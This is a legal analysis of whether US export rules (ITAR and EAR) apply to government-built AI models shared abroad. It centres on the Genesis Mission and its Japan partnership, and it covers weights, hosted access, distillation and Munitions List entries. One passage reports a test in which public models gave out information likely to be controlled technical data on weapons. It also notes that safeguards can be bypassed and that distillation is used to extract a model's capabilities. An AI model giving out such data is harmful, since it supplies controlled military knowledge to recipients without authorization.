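# Whether US Export Controls Would Apply to a Government-Built AI System Shared with a Foreign Government

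## The export control rules and the case of a government-built AI system

US export controls are the laws and regulations under which the federal government decides which weapons, goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and on what terms. They mostly bind companies and universities. A firm that wants to sell a military radar abroad, for example, must first apply for a license. How the rules work is less clear when the exporter is part of the government that wrote them. If a federal agency built an advanced AI system and gave it to a foreign government, or put it online for anyone to download, would it need a license, and from whom?

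Until recently, few people had reason to ask whether export controls would apply to a government-built AI system, because private companies built nearly all advanced models. The Energy Department now has a program to build its own, and a foreign government has joined the program.

### The Genesis Mission and Japan

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of a computing platform for AI-driven science and calls for using federal datasets to train "scientific foundation models", large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. By March 2026, the department had listed teams working on a foundation model for magnetic confinement fusion and on AI systems for the power grid and for quantum magnets. Its April fact sheet, *Genesis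 Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes plans to train models with up to a trillion parameters and to run AI in open, restricted and classified environments.

The mission has since expanded beyond the department. More than 15 agencies now take part, including the Defense Department (which the administration calls the War Department), according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), and the list of scientific challenges has grown from 26 to 33.

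Japan became the mission's first foreign partner on June 4, 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) describes eleven joint teams from twelve of the department's national laboratories, one of its user facilities (a site whose instruments outside scientists can apply to use) and twelve Japanese research institutions. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, subject to future appropriations. At the signing, Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, said the teams would work on 11 of the mission's then 26 challenges, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). A slide deck from Japan's science ministry, MEXT, *日本のAI for Scienceの取組と米国の「ジェネシス・ミッション」との連携について* (2026), lists areas that include fusion, biotechnology, materials design, advanced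 manufacturing and next-generation computing with AI, semiconductors and quantum machines. The United States already controls some exports by name in several of those fields.

So far, the two countries have agreed to share mostly research effort and computing time. The joint teams will have access to the department's supercomputers and to Japan's Fugaku. The department's announcement does not mention handing over a trained model. Yasuyoshi Kakita, a vice-minister at the Japanese ministry, said at the signing that talks on how to handle and share important data were still going on. FedScoop also reported that the signed statement of intent gives each country's researchers the same permissions and approvals as domestic researchers. That provision is in tension with export law, whose requirements often depend on a person's nationality and an item's destination. A statement of intent cannot amend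 a regulation, so the provision applies only as far as the export rules allow.

The exchange will probably include models before long. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operates Fugaku, has worked with the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Brookhaven laboratories on AI for science since 2023. In *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership*, RIKEN's president, Gonokami (2026), welcomed the deal and described Japan's aim as "AI sovereignty", with the country's own data, AI development and computers at the core. Gonokami did not ask for American models, and stressed the need to protect confidential information. But a partner with that aim will probably prefer its own copy of a model to an account on one that someone else runs. Gil expected to announce more partner countries before the end of 2026.

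Foreign governments could also get a model without any partnership. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, beginning with Genesis-Science-1.

Nothing in the executive order exempts any of this from export control. Section 5 requires the Energy Secretary to develop standard model-sharing agreements. The secretary must also adopt measures "requiring compliance with classification, privacy, and export-control requirements" for "non-Federal collaborators" who use the mission's datasets, models and computers. A separate clause directs the president's science adviser to identify opportunities for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate". The drafters evidently expected export rules to cover at least some of the sharing, but they did not specify which rules or which models. The compliance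 clause covers only outside collaborators, so it leaves open whether the department itself needs a license to share a model.

### Licenses and the two main sets of rules

An export license is the government's written permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. The applicant describes the item, names its recipients and explains what they will do with it. The licensing office consults other departments if necessary, then approves the application, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as a ban on passing the item to anyone else. Most American exports need no license, but the exporter must decide whether a given one does and is responsible for any mistake.

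Two offices run most of the US export control system. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under the Arms Export Control Act. The ITAR covers items on the US Munitions List, which range from firearms to warships and include military software. It also covers technical data, which is roughly the information needed to design, make, operate or repair a listed item, and "defense services", which means helping foreigners do those things. An export under the ITAR needs a license or other approval whatever the destination, including close allies, unless an exemption applies.

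The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, along with ordinary commercial goods and some less sensitive military items. The Commerce Control List assigns each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an export needs a license depends on that number, the destination, the recipient and the use. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license. However, Commerce can also restrict unlisted items, as it did in June 2026 with models from the AI company Anthropic.

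Both sets of rules also exempt certain transfers by or for the US government. Much of the analysis that follows depends on the scope of these exemptions, because without one the Energy Department would have to apply to the Commerce Department for permission to carry out the president's own program.

Recent federal documents on the subject can be confusing because, at the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence. It therefore covers the same systems as before, including quite modest ones, and the new name by itself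 does not change whether a model is under export control. Agencies have used the term inconsistently. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses it in the title, but half of the projects in the announcement still have "AI" in their names.

### What there is to hand over

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the American company Arcee AI, has 400 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A recipient can copy the weights and train them further, and the original owner has no reliable technical means of getting them back.

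Source code is the human-readable program that trains or runs the model. It can be valuable, but someone who has only the training code must still find the data and pay for the computing to produce a usable model. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user sends questions and receives answers over a network. The provider can log what the user does, refuse requests and end access at any time.

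The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains why a scientific institution might want the model's weights rather than hosted access. With the weights, it can run the model inside its own infrastructure, keep one version for years, adapt it to a specialized field and avoid permanent dependence on an outside provider. A foreign ministry or institute would have the same reasons. The page also warns that having the weights does not remove the need for permissions, audit logs and deployment controls, which the institution responsible for the work must design and enforce. This warning matters even more for export control, because the safeguards depend on the recipient once the weights are abroad.

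### What "government-built" can mean

The phrase "government-built AI system" covers several arrangements, which matter because a rule that exempts a federal agency does not automatically exempt a company working with it.

In the simplest case, federal employees design and train the model. They could work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology or at a military research laboratory. This would be unusual within the Energy Department, because federal staff run only one of its 17 national laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

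The government owns the other sixteen laboratories, but contractors operate them. UChicago Argonne LLC runs Argonne, for example, and UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge. The government owns the buildings and supercomputers and provides most of the money, but the researchers work for the contractor, which may also hold some of the rights in the software they write. The models that officials describe as coming from the national laboratories are usually built under this arrangement, by contractor employees rather than civil servants.

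A company can also build a model for the government or with it, and Genesis-Science-1 is close to this arrangement. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company leads model development, while department scientists and engineers at the laboratories supply reviewed scientific material. The department describes the result as its own initiative, but the company does much of the engineering. Ownership of the model and the right to send it abroad would depend on the agreement between the company and the department.

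Finally, an agency may use a company's model. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, would be the model provider at the national laboratories. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies putting resources into the mission's consortium. Nobody would ordinarily call these companies' models government-built, but it is less clear whether the label fits once a laboratory trains such a model further on federal data. The new version is partly the laboratory's work, but the company's license terms and any export restriction on the original may still limit what the laboratory can do with it.

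### Two invented examples

Two examples make the legal questions easier to follow. Both are invented, although the science model resembles projects that Genesis could plausibly produce.

| | The science model | The defense model |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Employees of the contractor that runs an Energy Department laboratory | A private company under a Defense Department contract |
| Purpose | Proposing new materials and planning experiments | Military planning |
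| Training data | Unclassified research data | Includes classified military data |
| Status | Unclassified | Classified |
| Recipient | A Japanese government research institute | The UK Ministry of Defence |
| Form of sharing | A copy of the weights on the institute's own servers in Japan | A copy of the weights on a classified British network |
| People involved | A visiting Japanese researcher works with the source code at the US laboratory | The company's engineers install the system and train British staff |

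It will also matter if the Energy Department instead keeps the science model's weights in the United States and gives the Japanese institute hosted access, or publishes the weights for everyone. Publishing the defense model is not realistic while it stays classified.

The examples involve Japan and the United Kingdom, both close US allies. A transfer to a country under a US arms embargo would be easier to assess, because it would face obstacles under almost any reading of the rules. The policy objections to a transfer to an ally are weaker, so the answer depends much more on what the regulations require.

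### The decisions in order

An official or lawyer would check the arms rules (the ITAR) before the dual-use rules (the EAR), because the EAR do not cover items that the State Department controls exclusively under the ITAR. They would look for government exemptions only after finding a requirement that applies. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. Does an export take place at all? Copying weights to a server in Japan, answering queries from Japan on a server in Tennessee and showing source code to a Japanese visitor in Illinois are different acts.
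2. Does the system, or the help that comes with it, fall under the ITAR?
3. If it does not, do its weights match an entry on the Commerce Control List?
4. If no entry fits, has Commerce restricted the model in some other way?
5. Where a license requirement exists, does a government exemption remove it, and does that exemption also protect the contractor?
6. Which laws outside the ITAR and the EAR, such as those on classified information, still bind the agency?
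7. Would publishing the weights take them outside the export rules, and may the agency publish them?
8. After the transfer, may the Japanese institute or the British ministry modify the model, or pass it to a company or a third country?
9. If someone breaks the rules, whom can the government punish, and how often has it done so?

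## Which ways of sharing an AI system count as an export

Sending a file over a network can be an export, as can a conversation with a foreign visitor in the United States or, for military systems, a training course. If an act is not an export, the analysis usually ends there, but even an export does not always need a license. The EAR cover nearly everything an American laboratory might share, since they apply to all items in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere in the world, with exceptions mainly for published material and for items that other agencies control. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that this coverage does not by itself create a license requirement.

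The table gives short answers for each way of sharing. The ITAR column assumes that the system is on the US Munitions List.

| Act | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights to a server abroad | Export | Export |
| Giving a foreigner source code or controlled know-how | Export, or deemed export inside the United States | The same, for technical data |
| Letting a foreign official run the system in the United States | Probably not, unless the session reveals source code or controlled technology | Probably, as a defense service |
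| Hosted access from abroad | Disputed; the published BIS opinions point to no | Probably, as a defense service |
| Helping a foreign military use the system | Only if controlled technology or software passes to it | Export, as a defense service |
| Storing encrypted, unclassified weights abroad | Not an export, on conditions | Not an export, on slightly stricter conditions |

### Copying the weights

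Under the EAR (15 CFR 734.13), an export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" made "in any manner". If the Energy Department laboratory uploads the science model's weights to the Japanese institute's servers, it exports them, just as it would by mailing a hard drive. ITAR § 120.50 uses the same wording for a "defense article", so copying the defense model to a British network would also be an export. Handing a drive containing the model to the British embassy in Washington would be one too, because the ITAR count the transfer of a defense article to an embassy as an export. The EAR treat transfers to embassies this way only for encryption software.

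Whether weights are "technology" or "software" makes no difference for a transfer abroad, because the EAR definition of an export covers any item. The distinction matters inside the United States, where releasing technology or source code "(but not object code)" to a foreign person is a "deemed export". Object code is the form of a program that a computer can execute but people cannot easily read.

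The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also treats access to them as probably a release of technology, and the rescinded control on weights, 4E091, was a technology entry. But weights also resemble object code, because a computer can use them and a person can't read much from them. Suppose a visiting Japanese researcher copies the science model's weights to a laptop in Illinois. The laboratory has already made a deemed export if weights are technology, but if they are more like object code, no export occurs until the laptop leaves the country. A cautious laboratory would assume that weights are technology.

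### Source code, know-how and foreign visitors

Source code and technology can be released to a foreign person without sending a file. Under 15 CFR 734.15, a release occurs through "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals technology or source code, and through "oral or written exchanges" of either. A video call in which laboratory staff explain to colleagues in Tokyo how they prepared the training data could be a release, just like an emailed manual. The information must meet the EAR's definition of technology, so a general explanation of how neural networks learn would not count.

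BIS set out its current definitions of export and release in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The State Department published comparable definitions for the ITAR at the same time. Under 22 CFR part 125, a US person needs DDTC's approval to export technical data to a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, unless an exemption applies.

Giving the visiting Japanese researcher access to the science model's source code is a deemed export to Japan, unless the code falls outside the EAR, for example because it is already public. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, it would not be a deemed export if the researcher had US permanent residence or protected status.

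Under the EAR, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, a release in the United States counts as an export to every country where the person is or ever was a citizen, or is now a permanent resident. A release to a researcher who was born in China and later became a Japanese citizen would therefore be an export only to Japan under the EAR, but to both Japan and China under the ITAR. China is under a US arms embargo, and most ITAR exemptions for technical data do not cover embargoed destinations. The science model will probably never raise this problem, but the defense model could if a British official who comes to the United States for training was once a citizen of another country.

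A visitor does not trigger a deemed export by walking past a screen. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access. A visitor who only types questions into the science model at the laboratory does not see its source code or weights, so under the EAR that visitor is in much the same position as someone with hosted access from Tokyo.

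### Helping a foreign military use the system

The ITAR also control "defense services", for which the EAR have no general equivalent. *§ 120.32 Defense service* in the Code of Federal Regulations covers giving foreigners "assistance (including training)" in activities that range from designing defense articles to operating and using them, wherever the help takes place. Performing such a service for a foreign person is an export under § 120.50.

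The company behind the defense model would therefore make at least two exports to the United Kingdom. It would export the model when it sent the weights, and a service when its engineers installed the system and trained British staff. The training would count as an export even if it took place in Virginia. Approval for the weights would not automatically cover the training, so the company would need to make sure that its license or exemption covered both.

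Another part of the definition covers military training of foreign units and forces, including "military advice". It does not mention defense articles, so it could apply to a system that is not on the Munitions List. If laboratory staff taught a Japanese military unit to plan operations with the science model, they might be performing a defense service even though the model is civilian. Teaching a research institute to use the model to look for new materials would not raise this issue.

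The definition of "defense service" may change. The State Department's *Revisions to Definition and Controls Related to Defense Services* (July 2024) proposed a new version, but the old wording was still in force in June 2026.

Where the defense model runs would matter less because defense services are also controlled. If the company kept the weights on American servers and gave British planners accounts, it would arguably be assisting foreign persons in the use of a defense article. A planning model's answers also look a lot like military advice. Giving foreigners controlled technical data is a defense service as well, and some of the answers would probably contain such data. A company that provided only a login, with no instruction, could argue that it was not giving "assistance", but it would be taking a considerable risk because the BIS opinions that favor hosted access interpret the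 EAR and do not bind the State Department.

### Storing encrypted weights abroad

Both sets of rules let the owner of a file store it abroad without exporting it, as long as nobody there can read it. Under 15 CFR 734.18, the technology or software must be unclassified and secured with "end-to-end encryption", meaning it stays encrypted from sender to intended recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be equally effective. The owner also must not intentionally store the file in any country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo.

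The ITAR version, § 120.54 in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets similar conditions for technical data and adds a few more. The owner may not send the data from an embargoed country or to a person in one, and the intended recipient must be the owner, a US person in the United States, or someone authorized.

The laboratory could therefore keep an encrypted backup of the science model in a Tokyo data center without exporting it. The export would happen when the laboratory gave the institute the means to open the file, which the EAR call "access information". This can be a password, a decryption key or even a file location, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Under 15 CFR 734.19, anyone who hands over access information knowing that this will release technology without a required authorization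 needs a comparable authorization for the handover.

The encryption rules are useful for backups but less useful for a working system, because a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. They do not help with the defense model because it is classified.

### Why BIS has not treated hosted access as an export

Hosted access is harder to classify. Suppose the science model's weights stay on a server in Tennessee and researchers at the Japanese institute send the model questions. The laboratory sends back answers, but no weights or code. BIS published three advisory opinions on cloud computing between 2009 and 2014, and all three support the view that the laboratory has not exported the model.

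In the earliest opinion, BIS (2009) considered companies that rent out computing capacity over the internet. It concluded that the service "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, BIS said that a provider does export any controlled software or instructions for using the service that it sends to the customer. It added that a US person needs a license for any service that the person knows will directly assist certain foreign missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. That restriction applies even when the service is not subject to the EAR, so a laboratory would have to comply even if its model never left the United States.

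In a 2011 opinion, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider is not the exporter of its customers' data and so makes no deemed export when a foreign network administrator monitors that data. Clif Burns of Export Law Blog, in *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), thought this was backwards, because a person who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export whether or not that person is an exporter in the ordinary sense. His criticism seems right, and it makes the opinion a weak precedent for a laboratory whose own foreign staff can access the weights.

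The closest precedent for a hosted AI model is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned software that customers use on the provider's servers without downloading it. BIS found "no export of software", and therefore no basis for requiring a license when foreign government users ran certain restricted encryption programs this way. The Japanese institute is also a government user and would also be running software that stays in the United States. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining what that technology might be. For an AI model, the obvious candidate is the content of the answers.

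Latham & Watkins points out that these opinions are specific to their facts, deal with cloud providers rather than users, and were never a complete set of rules. The facts of the 2009 opinion in particular differ from those of a hosted AI model. Those customers brought their own data and the provider could not see what they were running, whereas an AI provider supplies the program and can log every question. The 2014 opinion fits better because that provider also supplied the software.

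The text of the regulations supports the same conclusion. As Harvard Law Review argues, a user who sends a prompt and receives a reply never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to call the exchange a release of the model. The essay also relies on the exclusion of object code from deemed exports. That exclusion helps a foreign user inside the United States more than a user in Tokyo, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. The best argument for the Tokyo user is that the model itself was not sent anywhere.

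Cloud providers have based their compliance on this reading for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving Commerce clear authority over remote access. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* 369 to 22. The bill would amend ECRA, the statute that authorizes the EAR, to let Commerce regulate a foreign person's access to an item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", if the Secretary of Commerce determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

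As far as public sources show, the bill has not become law. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate. In December 2025, Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which went to the Senate Banking Committee. The advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the legislation on June 25, 2026, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as a way to close a "dangerous loophole". Five days later, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the legislation as pending.

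The sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese developers renting American chips they are not allowed to buy. But the House bill does not mention chips, and its definition covers any item under ECRA, so Commerce could probably apply it to hosted models. The Senate version specifically mentions remote access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance.

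Mayer Brown infers from the Remote Access Security Act that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power to control remote access, and McCormick said as much when introducing the Senate version. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is slightly more cautious, stating that the 2018 statute "does not explicitly address remote access". The inference is reasonable, but it is limited evidence of what the statute means, because courts are generally wary of using a later, unfinished bill to interpret an earlier statute, and Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt. The House vote is better evidence of how lawmakers and the industry understood the rules in January 2026 than of what the statute means.

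Even if the bill passed, the Japanese institute would not automatically need a license to query the science model, because Commerce would still have to write regulations specifying which items and users are covered. The definition also applies only when the user is somewhere "other than where the item is physically located", so it would cover a researcher in Tokyo but might not cover a Japanese colleague sitting beside the server.

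### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce has since acted as though it already had the power. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models without a license, which treated access to a model as an export of it. According to Harvard Law Review, the department will probably defend that position by pointing to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The argument would be that if a developer can reproduce much of what a model can do from its answers, giving someone access to the model is close to giving them the model itself. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, use distillation to extract capabilities from its models.

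The risk is real, but the argument does not fit the regulations well. BIS has taken the position that potential access to technology is not a release, and distillation is only a possibility until someone carries it out. Harvard Law Review also compares distillation with reverse engineering. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also produces a new set of weights rather than revealing the old one. The risk of distillation is a good reason for Congress to pass a remote-access law, but it gives little support to the claim that existing law already covers every login.

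Commerce might have a stronger argument under 15 CFR 734.19(b), which BIS added in December 2024. Under that provision, a license key that lets someone use software needs the same level of authorization as the software itself. Commerce could argue that an account on a hosted model is such a key. But the provision seems to be written for customers who have, or will get, the software or hardware that the key unlocks, and customers of a hosted model do not get it.

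Distillation is also easier to manage between two governments than on a public website. The laboratory would know who its users were and could limit how many questions they asked. It could also prohibit training on the answers, although it might have trouble detecting a breach.

### Answers as controlled technology

A narrower theory, that a model's answers can themselves be exports, avoids most of these problems. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might try to control: the weights, the answers and access to the running model. Technology under the EAR is, roughly, information needed to develop, produce or use another item. If a user in Tokyo learns from a model how to make something on the Commerce Control List, the provider has sent controlled information out of the country, whether or not it has also exported the model.

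Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both sets of rules define controlled information by what it is for, regardless of who or what produced it. A detailed schematic of a missile guidance system is therefore controlled whether an engineer or a model created it.

The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute of whether current models can produce ITAR-controlled technical data. The institute worked with an ITAR expert who used to help DDTC decide which items fall under State Department control. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions covering several categories of the US Munitions List, and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

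The test, which the institute described as a proof of concept, showed that the problem exists but did not measure how often the models gave controlled answers. Nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were correct. The institute also withheld the categories it tested to avoid giving readers a guide, so outsiders would find it hard to check the findings. "Likely" controlled was the testers' judgment rather than a ruling by DDTC. However, a determined user would probably have got more out of the same models by trying to bypass the safeguards.

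Both sets of rules exclude public information, but this exclusion may not cover all of a model's output, even though much of it is already public. Just Security gives three reasons. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. The ITAR recognize only certain channels of publication, such as libraries and bookstores, so material on an ordinary website may not qualify. And a reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

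The theory also has limits. Mayer Brown notes that the statute defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, while the EAR use the word "required". Under either definition, Commerce would have to identify that item, which it did not do in the June order. Controls on a model's answers also would not easily justify cutting off the whole model. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all access would depend on showing that the provider's filters do not work.

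Hosted access to the science model would therefore not entirely avoid export controls. Most of the model's answers would probably need no license for Japan. A suggestion for a better battery material, for example, is unlikely to match anything on the control list, but detailed instructions for making a listed aerospace composite might. The laboratory would have to consider what the model can explain as well as where its weights are.

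### Who exports an answer

Just Security argues that if a closed model's answer is controlled, the exporter is the company that built the system and gave the user access. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. The foreign user is the recipient, and only the company can screen users or install filters. Civil liability under the export rules is strict, meaning the government need not prove intent or carelessness, so a company might be liable even if a user tricked its model into answering.

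The 2009 BIS opinion supports the opposite view. BIS concluded that when customers export data produced with rented computing power, the provider is not ordinarily the exporter, because the customers get the main benefit. It also noted that a foreign customer cannot be the exporter, because the exporter must be in the United States. Applied to AI, that reasoning could leave a controlled answer with no exporter, which BIS is unlikely to accept. The cases also differ because the customer in 2009 supplied the data and the program, whereas an AI provider's own model writes the answer. Just Security's view is probably better, but neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when the article appeared.

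A company might develop the government's science model while the contractor running the laboratory hosts it and decides who gets an account. The contractor would then be the more natural exporter under Just Security's reasoning, because it controls access. The Energy Department might direct the arrangement, so the contract should specify who checks the model's answers and applies for any license.

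A laboratory could check who receives controlled information more easily than a public chatbot company can. Chatbot providers often cannot verify users' location or citizenship, and an expert can need hours to decide whether a single technical answer is controlled. The laboratory would know its Japanese users by name. It could also use a technology control plan, a set of procedures that national laboratories already have for controlled work, with logging, staff screening and restricted access. The same plan could cover foreign researchers inside the laboratory, who might otherwise receive controlled answers from an early version of the model with fewer safeguards. Someone would still have to decide which subjects the model may discuss with which users.

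If the Japanese institute has its own copy of the weights, the model produces its answers on servers in Japan. The laboratory no longer sends those answers and cannot see or filter them, so it would have to settle any concern about what the model can explain before sending the weights.

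## Whether the system falls under the arms export rules

The first question is whether the AI system is on the US Munitions List, because a listed system is not subject to the EAR, Commerce's export rules. If the system is not listed, the EAR apply and the ITAR mostly do not. The main exception is military training of foreign forces, which the ITAR still cover.

A State Department license for a defense article may also cover ordinary commercial items that accompany it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions*. The company behind the defense model could therefore send commercial servers to Britain on the same license as the weights, but the Commerce Department would still have jurisdiction over any later transfer of the servers.

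### How to read the list

The list has 21 categories, and exporters usually classify their own items. *General Policies and Processes*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations), sets out the order of review. The exporter finds the category that suits the item's general characteristics, then looks for an entry that matches what the item does. Some entries describe an item outright, while others cover anything "specially designed" for a listed item. If an item fits both kinds, the exporter should use the entry that describes it outright.

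Under a note to § 120.3, the intended use of an item after export is not, by itself, a factor in whether the arms export rules cover it. The Japanese institute's peaceful purposes would not keep the science model off the list, and an ordinary commercial chatbot would not be covered just because the UK Ministry of Defence bought it.

A "defense article" is any item or technical data on the list. The definition includes "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data" about listed items. The drafters presumably meant physical models, but "other items" could arguably include a file of weights.

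The eCFR's *Technical data* defines "technical data" to include information required for a defense article, classified information relating to defense articles, and software "directly related" to them. The definition excludes public-domain information and the general scientific and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

The ITAR define software to include algorithms, application programs and operating systems, but do not mention weights. Weights are probably software when they come with the code that runs them. If they are information, they can still be technical data, provided that a defense article requires them. Whether weights are software or technology therefore matters less under the ITAR than under the EAR.

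The definitions do not cover the term "directly related". A program that plans a missile's route is directly related to the missile, but a word processor used to write the missile's manual is not. Many military AI systems fall between these two examples, so the exporter has to make a judgment.

Under the eCFR's *Specially designed*, software is "specially designed" if development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the function or performance described in the list entry, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. There are several exclusions. The most useful ones for AI cover software that its developers knew would work with both listed and unlisted items, and general-purpose software that they built with no particular item in mind.

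A developer can rely on those two exclusions only if documents from the time of development, such as contracts, design papers or marketing plans, support them. A laboratory that wants to share a model in 2028 should therefore record the model's purpose when it starts the project. It also cannot avoid learning about obvious military uses and then claim ignorance, because the definition treats willful avoidance of facts as knowledge.

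### Software for a listed weapon or intelligence system

The entries that seem most relevant to AI do not mention it by name but describe functions, some of which AI systems now perform. For example, the eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* includes flight control systems that let drones swarm and radars that recognize targets automatically. Whether or not it is called AI, a model trained to fly a drone swarm would be part of a listed system or software directly related to one.

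Three entries matter most for a planning or intelligence model:

- Category XI(a)(5) covers certain military command and control systems, including those specially designed to network or employ particular listed weapons.
- Category XI(b) covers electronic systems and software specially designed for intelligence purposes that, among other things, "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum. A model built to summarize intercepted radio traffic would fit.
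- Category IX(b)(4) covers software that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons, unless another entry already covers it.

A revision to the intelligence entry that took effect in December 2014 dropped the words about analyzing information, and the State Department later realized that exporters might think certain intelligence-analytics software was no longer on the list. It restored the words in July 2015 as a temporary measure, which it has kept extending. In August 2026, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended the measure again, to August 30, 2028. After that, the entry is due to lose both those words and its reference to software. A model for analyzing intercepts might still count as software directly related to listed equipment, but the case for treating a standalone program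 as off the list would be stronger.

This rule is the recent change to the list that comes closest to addressing AI, but it does not mention AI. DDTC also does not appear to have published guidance on whether model weights can be defense articles.

Some other entries could cover a scientific model because they do not depend on why someone built the software. Category XIII(i) includes software for predicting radar cross sections, which measure how visible an object is to radar. Category XVI(b) covers tools that simulate the environments nuclear detonations create, or how those environments affect equipment and people. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories do a lot of this work, parts of which fall under separate nuclear law.

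### Items that the Defense Department pays to develop

Several categories include developmental items that the Defense Department funds. For AI, the relevant entry is Category XI(a)(7), which covers "developmental electronic equipment or systems" under contracts or other funding authorizations dated July 1, 2015 or later. The entry does not mention software, but the ITAR's definition of a system includes it, so a model that a company delivers on dedicated hardware would fit fairly easily. If the company delivers only weights, the State Department would probably have to argue that they are software directly related to a developmental system.

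There are exceptions for items in production, items that DDTC has already assigned to Commerce, and items that the contract identifies "as being developed for both civil and military applications". The exceptions do not apply if another entry on the list describes the item.

The production exception suits AI poorly. The eCFR's *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research* defines development as all stages before serial production, and AI models don't go through serial production. A new version that changes a product's basic performance is also in development until it enters production itself. A company that retrains its model every few months could not safely rely on this exception.

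The exception for civil and military projects is more useful, and a sentence in the contract may be enough to qualify for it. Energy Department money alone does not trigger the entry, so the entry does not cover the science model as described. But the Defense Department also takes part in the Genesis Mission. If it paid for some of the model's development, the laboratory should check that the funding document identified both civil and military uses.

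### Classified systems

Category XVII of the Munitions List covers all articles "classified in the interests of national security" that the list does not describe elsewhere, along with related technical data and services. A classified AI system is therefore on the list whatever it does. A classified model for scheduling building maintenance would be a defense article, though an identical unclassified model would not.

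An item counts as classified under the ITAR if it is classified under Executive Order 13526 (the order that governs national security secrets) and a security classification guide, or under another government's corresponding rules. DDTC does not decide whether an item is classified. The agency that wants to share a system may therefore also control the classification that puts it on the list. If the agency properly declassified the maintenance model, the model would no longer fall under Category XVII, and this would not require a decision by the State Department.

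Declassifying the system would not free it from the rules if a different entry applied. Some entries also cover items that contain classified software or that someone is developing "using classified information". Category IX(b)(5) has such a clause for simulators, so it could cover a military simulation model trained on classified data even if the model itself was unclassified. The clause is in the present tense, so a company might argue that it stops applying when development ends, but relying on this argument without asking DDTC would be a serious risk.

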